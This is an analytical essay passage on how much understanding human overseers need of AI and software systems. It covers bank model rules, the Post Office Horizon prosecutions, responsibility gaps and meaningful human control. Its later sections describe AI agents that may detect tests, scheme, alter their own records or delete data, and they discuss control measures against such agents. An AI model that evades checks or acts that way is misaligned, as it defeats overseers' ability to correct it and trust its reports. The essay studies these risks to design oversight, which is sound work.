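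These experts should check whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its assumptions, its data and its makers' choices. They should also compare its predictions with what happened. A bank that buys a model should understand its design, data and performance, even if the seller keeps the code secret. Supervisors accept that when a model's theory is hard to evaluate, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical, which allows for trained networks.

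Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. Management Solutions, a consultancy, notes that the 2011 text had no such size threshold and defined models more broadly. The lender's three-term formula might fall outside the new definition because it is so simple, or inside it because an analyst derived the weights from old accounts.

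None of this gives anything to an applicant who is refused credit, but a separate American law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal. A lender in the United States therefore also has to understand its individual decisions.

The April guidance left out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself. Supervisors called both "novel and rapidly evolving". In a spring report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), the OCC acknowledged that banks might expand their use of such systems for "material financial decisions" and listed a lack of explainability among the difficulties. By October, supervisors were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs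 ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published an AI framework for its examiners. It creates no new duties, but it indicates what examiners may ask banks. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that examiners may consider whether anyone can explain or trace a system's output, how serious its mistakes would be, and whether the bank could reverse them. A bank could lose more money through a simple system it fully understands than through a more complex one. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based program with permission to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

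The OCC also wants human oversight to be more than a formality, so a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject what the system proposes. Examiners may doubt a process in which one person approves a very large number of actions. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records that would let someone reconstruct an agent's important actions. Those records would help people understand a single decision after it was made, when the money may already be gone.

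### When the courts assumed the computer was right

English criminal courts used to require anyone who relied on a computer's records as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing the rule. The Commission thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data, and that proving a complex system reliable was becoming impractical. Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had also wanted the change.

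Parliament repealed section 69 with effect from 2000, and courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. That presumption seems reasonable for a text message or a shop's till, but the Therac-25's makers had also thought that their machine could not give an overdose.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches and were liable for losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded that sub-postmasters make it up, and prosecuted many of them. According to Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's figures.

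Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland transferred £8,000 in cash to another outlet. The screen didn't close when it should have, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. This made her accounts wrong by £24,000, and nothing on the screen showed why.

Even very reliable software would have produced some false shortfalls. If 12,000 branches each drew up accounts every month and the software got one account in 1,000 wrong, 144 of the 144,000 accounts each year would be wrong. Prosecutors look for branches where money seems to be missing, so the software's mistakes would be heavily overrepresented among the cases they choose. Even if Horizon was nearly always right, that could still be poor evidence against a particular sub-postmaster.

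A defendant could overcome the presumption that a computer was working properly by producing evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu already knew about a bug that could cause errors in a branch's accounts, but nobody told her lawyers. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

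A group of 555 former sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving it, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

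Section 69 might not have saved them. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly, although she was not a computer expert. A Post Office manager might have given similar evidence about Horizon and believed it. But the old rule did make the prosecution address whether the computer was working properly, and a defence lawyer could then have asked the manager how he knew.

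In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. Ministers were cautious. They blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that no change to the presumption could stop people from misleading a court. They were partly right, because the Post Office hid what it knew. But the presumption made that easy, since the Post Office didn't have to show that its Horizon software worked unless the defendant already had evidence that it didn't.

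Prosecutors also worry that cases could take longer if they had to prove that every device was working, Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports. The ministry has suggested treating ordinary digital material, such as text messages, differently from evidence that software generates. Experts had already offered a compromise in the IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which the ministry had requested. Anyone relying on a computer's records would first disclose its known errors and how its owners manage them. They would not have to prove that the computer was reliable unless the disclosure raised a real doubt. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, would go further and put the burden of proving reliability on prosecutors and software developers from the start.

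The compromise seems to suit most cases better. Known errors are easy to disclose if the owner has kept a list, and Misra would have learned about the bug before her trial. The compromise would work less well for a trained network, whose makers may have no list to disclose because nobody has found the errors yet.

As of late 2026, the government does not seem to have reformed the presumption. The call for evidence has closed, and the Starmer government that issued it has left office. The government has moved faster on the related problem of disclosure. In July 2026 it accepted proposals to let police use AI to sort and summarise the material they gather in an investigation, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Officers need the help, since an average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents. But if the software overlooks an error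 log among them, the defendant may never learn there was anything to challenge.

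## How much understanding is enough for which decision?

Seema Misra's lawyers couldn't ask about a Horizon bug that nobody had told them existed, and overseers often don't know about the errors they are supposed to catch. A loan officer may have full authority to overrule the network, but he has no reason to use it unless he has some sign that a decision is wrong. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes a similar problem with automated weapons, whose operators get limited information and little time, and tend to accept the machine's proposals.

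If nobody could have known that a decision was wrong, it is also hard to say who should answer for it.

### Can everyone be blameless?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses the example of a candle to show that responsibility depends on control. If someone burns her house down with an ordinary candle, people hold her responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. Similarly, an operator learns from a machine's manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it and makes her answerable for using it.

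Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. Suppose the lifts in an office tower learn by trial and error where people will be waiting. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs her company a lot of money. Neither the building's manager nor the manufacturer told the lifts to do that, and the program may be working as intended, since learning by trial and error involves making errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, and calls this a responsibility gap. Society could avoid it by giving up such machines, but he doesn't consider that realistic.

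There is still an obvious case for holding the manufacturer responsible, though. It couldn't have predicted this particular wait, but it could have predicted that lifts which learn from their errors would sometimes leave people stranded, and it could have added a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate issue. Kroll would treat it as the main issue, because he holds people responsible for having had good enough reasons to put a system into use.

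The law can also make someone pay for harm without finding anyone at fault, as many countries do with the owners of dangerous animals. This would compensate the executive's company. But a patient misdiagnosed by a machine may also want somebody to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again, and a hospital may pay promptly yet have nobody who can do either.

So the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias suggests. The case for it is strongest when the makers tested a machine carefully and warned people about its limits, but it still failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. Matthias mentions a Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm while its operator's radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. People can probably accept that when a rover is lost, but they will find it much harder to accept when a patient is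 harmed.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to prevent such gaps. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and diplomats were discussing it at the United Nations a year later. The idea is that people must remain in control of decisions to use force, and responsible for them. Many governments like the phrase but have never agreed on what it means.

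*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for meaningful human control. It argues that involving a person is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved but controls very little.

The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures, but it relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The researchers had trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. The network would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a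 lender's network that relied on postcodes might refuse a reliable borrower because of where she lived.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of the accident. We blame a drunk driver even if he was unable to steer, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. A pilot may have only a second to react when a collision-avoidance system takes over, so her duty is to check beforehand that the system will let her do what she ought to do. She can't inspect everything herself, so if she made reasonable checks and the design was bad, the designers are responsible.

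On this account, a car that brakes by itself could be under meaningful human control, and a supervisor who is ready to switch a machine off might still lack such control.

One difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. The lender wants to make money and the applicant wants a fair hearing, so a network could follow the lender's reasons perfectly and still treat her badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, and that people who disagree about which reasons matter may also disagree about whether the system is under control.

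The tracing condition also leaves open how much the responsible person has to understand. If she must know the mechanism of a trained network, nobody qualifies. If reading the manual is enough, a company could appoint somebody to take the blame and change nothing else. It seems most reasonable to require her to know when the system is likely to fail and what would happen if it did, but how well she must know this depends on what the system is for.

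Wood and Rebera worry less about missing knowledge. They argue that people with good character and well-trained judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the systems do. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier, while an experienced officer sees a reason not to attack him. They also point out that people can exhaust their capacity for judgment, so an organisation shouldn't use it up on cases that don't need it. That concern fits the case of the experts who had 15 seconds to check each of an AI's grades. But an officer's judgment can only help if he sees the case in time, and the word "sufficient" doesn't settle how much he needs to know.

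### What raises or lowers the requirement

Liu and Xu describe a simple way to decide how much to delegate. A system can handle low-risk work by itself. For medium-risk work, such as moderating online posts, it can propose decisions under a person's supervision. For high-risk work, such as surgery, it can only assist, and a person must decide.

The level of risk alone doesn't settle who must understand a system, or when. An airbag's decision to inflate is a matter of life and death, but it has to happen within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for the driver to approve it. Instead, engineers must have understood the decision years earlier.

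At least five things seem to matter:

- *Stakes.* How much harm could one wrong decision do, and to how many people?
- *Reversibility.* Could anyone put it right afterwards?
- *Time.* Could a person notice the mistake and act before the harm is done? Wiener's objection to the off switch was largely about this.
- *Visibility.* Would anyone find out that the decision was wrong?
- *Strategic behaviour.* Might the system behave well only when it detects that people are checking it, or work around their checks?

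Visibility is easy to underrate. Suppose the lender's network makes 200 decisions a day, and a single fault causes it to wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, or two people a day. If the lender reviews the network once a year, after 250 working days, the fault will have affected 500 people. With monthly reviews, it would affect about 42. Halving the error rate but keeping the yearly review would only reduce the number to 250, so in this case the lender would do better to check more often than to buy a better network, provided the checks can find the fault.

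The following comparison is the author's own synthesis, not a legal test, and others might reasonably fill in some boxes differently.

| | Spam filter | Credit decision | Medical triage | Agent with access to live computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low | Moderate, sometimes high | Very high | Low to very high |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Yes, for a few weeks | Often, but slowly | Sometimes not | Depends on the action |
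| Time to intervene | Days | Days or weeks | Minutes | Seconds or less |
| Would anyone notice? | Often | Rarely, if the network refuses a good borrower | Sometimes too late | Not if the agent can alter the records |
| Could the system act strategically? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Minimum understanding | Behaviour, roughly | Design, behaviour of each important group's results, and single decisions | Design and behaviour, in detail | All four kinds, or strict limits on what it can do |

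A person can use a spam filter well without knowing why it hid a particular message, as long as she knows that it sometimes hides real ones and where it puts them. That knowledge isn't enough if she is waiting for a job offer and never looks in the folder, or if the filter deletes messages immediately. The filter would still identify spam the same way, but its mistakes would be harder to see and impossible to undo.

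The credit decision needs more understanding because neither a refused applicant nor the lender can easily tell whether the network was wrong. Somebody at the lender has to know where the data came from and how the network treats each important group, and somebody has to be able to tell the applicant what counted against her. In many places the law already requires this explanation. The lender probably doesn't need to know the network's mechanism if it keeps checking the results.

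Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment. Suppose 200 people come to an emergency department each day and ten need help immediately. If a program wrongly tells one in twenty of those ten to wait, it misjudges an average of one urgent patient every two days, and some of these patients may die before anyone notices. The hospital needs to know which patients the program gets wrong. It also needs to know what the program learned to predict, which was the problem with the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as safer.

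The hospital can also reduce what it needs to know by delegating less. It could let a nurse assess everyone and allow the program only to move people up the queue. If the program then overlooked a patient, that mistake would not make her wait longer than she would have without the program. But if the program wrongly moved 40 people up the queue each day, everyone they passed would wait longer.

The agent is the hardest of the four. It might usually rename files, but with the same permissions it could also delete a customer database or publish a password. Barrett and colleagues mention recent incidents in which OpenAI models deleted the contents of hard disks. At one action a second, an agent can take 600 actions while its overseer is away for ten minutes. Asking her to approve each one doesn't help much because, as Lumbroso notes, several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose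 consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available.

An agent's good record is weak evidence if the agent might recognise a test, and current tools explain too little of its mechanism to make up for that. For now, it is usually sensible to limit the damage the agent can do. It can work on a copy of the data, with backups it can't reach, a spending limit, and a log it can't edit. A backup won't make a published password secret again, so the agent shouldn't have the password unless it needs it.

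### A robotics firm considers a coding agent

A company's managers may believe they understand such an agent because they have a thick document about it. For systems that could do serious harm, the document is often a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough. Writing a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this is changing, because companies are more rushed and AI can write documents that look coherent even if nobody has understood them.

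They therefore propose that the person who makes the decision should also show that she understands it. To try this out, they invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work next to people in car factories and laboratories. It wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The person deciding is the head of product development, and she has to understand four things:

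1. *The safety justification*, meaning the argument and evidence that the agent won't cause unacceptable harm.
2. *The system in its context*, which includes the agent, its permissions, the checks on its code, the robots and the places where they work.
3. *The decision*, including what it is for and what follows if she gets it wrong.
4. *The choice of question.* RobotCorp wants faster programming, and it might get that by training its engineers or buying better tools. Someone could understand the other three perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

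For each of these, she has to show the five abilities that Barrett and colleagues expect of someone who understands. The tests below are the ones they drafted for the safety justification:

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Reason | Reconstruct why the team stopped assuming that checks designed for human programmers would work on an AI |
| Explain | Describe the argument, without help, to someone new to it, who must then be able to restate it |
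| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if the model changed halfway through, before seeing an expert's answer |
| Challenge | Find an error that an expert has planted in the safety case |
| Revise | No test yet, but she should be able to say how the case would have to change to support the decision |

The person making the decision doesn't have to understand everything herself. She can rely on an engineer for part of the argument if she knows what that part does and can say why she trusts the engineer. She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and records whether her decision depends on each item. For example, if she needs only a test's result, she can note that she doesn't know how the test works and move on. If the decision does depend on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, justify relying on someone who knows it, or not decide.

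This is a sensible way to treat ignorance because it lets a manager admit what she doesn't know. It also partly answers the objection about aspirin. A patient can decide whether to take one without understanding the chemistry, but she needs to know whether she has a stomach ulcer.

RobotCorp's team began with a real safety case, published in 2025, in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal that its users don't share. The team found they couldn't rely on this safety case. It covered Google's own use of the model and assumed Google's oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. It was about "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The reviewers had also raised objections that nobody had resolved.

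So the team wrote their own case. Its main claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use of the agent would be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They divided the allowance like this:

1/20,000 for human malice + 1/40,000 for the agent's mistakes + 1/40,000 for scheming = 1/10,000

These numbers are more precise than the evidence justifies. By the rule of three, supporting the total by testing alone would take 30,000 harmless three-month periods, or 7,500 years, so RobotCorp would have to argue for it from the strength of its separate protections. Barrett and colleagues admit that the target isn't derived from anything.

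The checks on the code don't assume that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent. Every change has to match an approved requirement. Several different tools examine it, on computers the agent can't alter. Another program examines the agent's changes together, in case the agent has spread something harmful over several that each look innocent. For safety-relevant changes, two people review the code, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If anyone confirms that the agent has been scheming, the company suspends it and withdraws everything it wrote since the last clean version. The robots also have physical limits that the software can't override, the kind of protection the makers of the Therac-25 removed.

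The team still had 18 objections on their list, including that the agent might act faster than anyone could respond. They eventually changed the head of product development's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building the protections and gathering the evidence. That decision requires much less understanding, because she can stop the work at any time and no robot will have run the agent's code.

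Barrett and colleagues count this as a success for their method, and it is probably what a careful company would do. But it meant they never reached the difficult decision. Most of the evidence in the case is marked as still to be gathered. They didn't work out how much risk would remain, or compare the cost of the protections with the value of faster programming.

A team of four worked on the trial for 12 weeks, playing both the experts and the decision-makers. Writing the statements made them notice gaps in their own understanding, which is encouraging. But nobody has taken the tests yet, so the team can't say whether managers who pass make better decisions than those who fail. Researchers could find out by giving managers several safety cases, some with a fatal flaw, and seeing who approves the flawed ones.

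In a large company, important doubts could also get lost before they reach the chief executive. She might rely on the technology chief, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of the three passes on 90% of the important doubts, only about 73% will reach her. Barrett and colleagues leave open how she could show that her trust in this chain is justified.

They also suggest that companies selling AI models should supply safety cases that customers can build on, as component suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. Each safety case would state under what conditions the model is safe to use and how it can fail. With one, RobotCorp would have saved a good deal of work and known from the start what it was agreeing to.

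### What would have changed the decision?

Lumbroso starts from individual choices, of which an agent may make hundreds in a day. He wants every consequential choice to come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. His concern is that an approval may be a rubber stamp, which he defines as "approval invariant to content", meaning the reviewer would have said yes whatever the proposal was. A reviewer who states what would have made her say no at least gives others something to check.

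A lender's clerk already explains what would have changed a decision when he tells an applicant that the lender would have refused her the loan if she had missed one more payment. For an agent's choices, Lumbroso uses a record with five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reasons, how confident the agent is, and what would change the recommendation.

One of his examples is an agent choosing how people will sign in to a mobile app. It could give each user a short-lived pass that renews itself, or have a central server check every request. The agent recommends the passes because they suit mobile apps, but it records that the central server would be better if a security review requires the company to be able to lock someone out from their next request.

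Lumbroso proposes testing such a record in two steps:

1. Someone who wasn't involved reads the record and predicts what the agent would choose if the situation changed. If the security review demands immediate lockouts, she should predict a switch to the central server. If only the app's colours change, she should predict no switch.
2. Someone gives the same model the original task again, once as it was and once with the change, but without the record. They then compare its choices with her prediction.

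The second step matters because a model could easily produce a plausible but false condition, much as Claude described carrying the 1. If the security requirement changes and the model still chooses the passes, the stated condition may have had nothing to do with its choice. But the model may instead have found a way to add immediate lockouts to the passes, so a failed prediction is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove the record false. A correct prediction shows only that the record was a useful guide to what the model would do, not that the choice was good.

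The model also has to be fairly consistent. Suppose that on the same task it chooses the passes 80% of the time and the server otherwise. Two runs would then disagree 32% of the time even if nothing had changed, so testers would need to repeat each run many times.

People may not fill in the records properly. Lumbroso checked ten conditions that he and his collaborators had written in real projects. Each was supposed to describe what would make a choice wrong, but all ten gave the consequence of a wrong choice instead, such as losing a week's work. The consequence may be accurate, but it doesn't help a reader recognize a wrong choice. An agent that learns to write records people approve of could produce thousands that are just as useless.

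He hasn't yet run the test on any case, and his examples of successful delegation come mostly from his own work. Someone also has to decide which choices are consequential enough to record, and an agent might leave out the one that matters. Still, the test would be easy to try. A company could test a small random sample of records each week without understanding the model's mechanism.

The two proposals would work well together. RobotCorp's head of product development could use Lumbroso's test to find out whether the agent's stated reasons predict its choices, then record the result in her register. Neither proposal specifies how accurate the predictions must be before she lets the agent write code for a robot that works next to people.

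### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

Developers have to make this kind of judgment about their own models. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Anthropic objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds, and a better understanding of Claude wouldn't remove that objection. Dario Amodei wrote that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight they can't be trusted to show the judgment of trained soldiers. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. The department thought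 the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

By the five factors above, Amodei's caution looks justified. A mistaken attack kills people, nobody can undo it, and there may be no time to stop it. The mistake may also be hard to discover if the only record of the victims' identities comes from the system that attacked them. The department could reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes too, and that an enemy may not wait for better evidence. Both points are true, but they justify testing such weapons thoroughly and don't make an unreliable one safer to use.

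Other opponents of autonomous weapons would not be satisfied by any test or any amount of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe their position, held by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is.

In his objection, Amodei says roughly what would change his mind, as Lumbroso would want, but not how reliable the weapons would have to be or who would check. Showing that a weapon very rarely attacks civilians by mistake would take thousands of realistic encounters. Nearly all of those would have to come from exercises, which have the weakness Wiener saw in war games.
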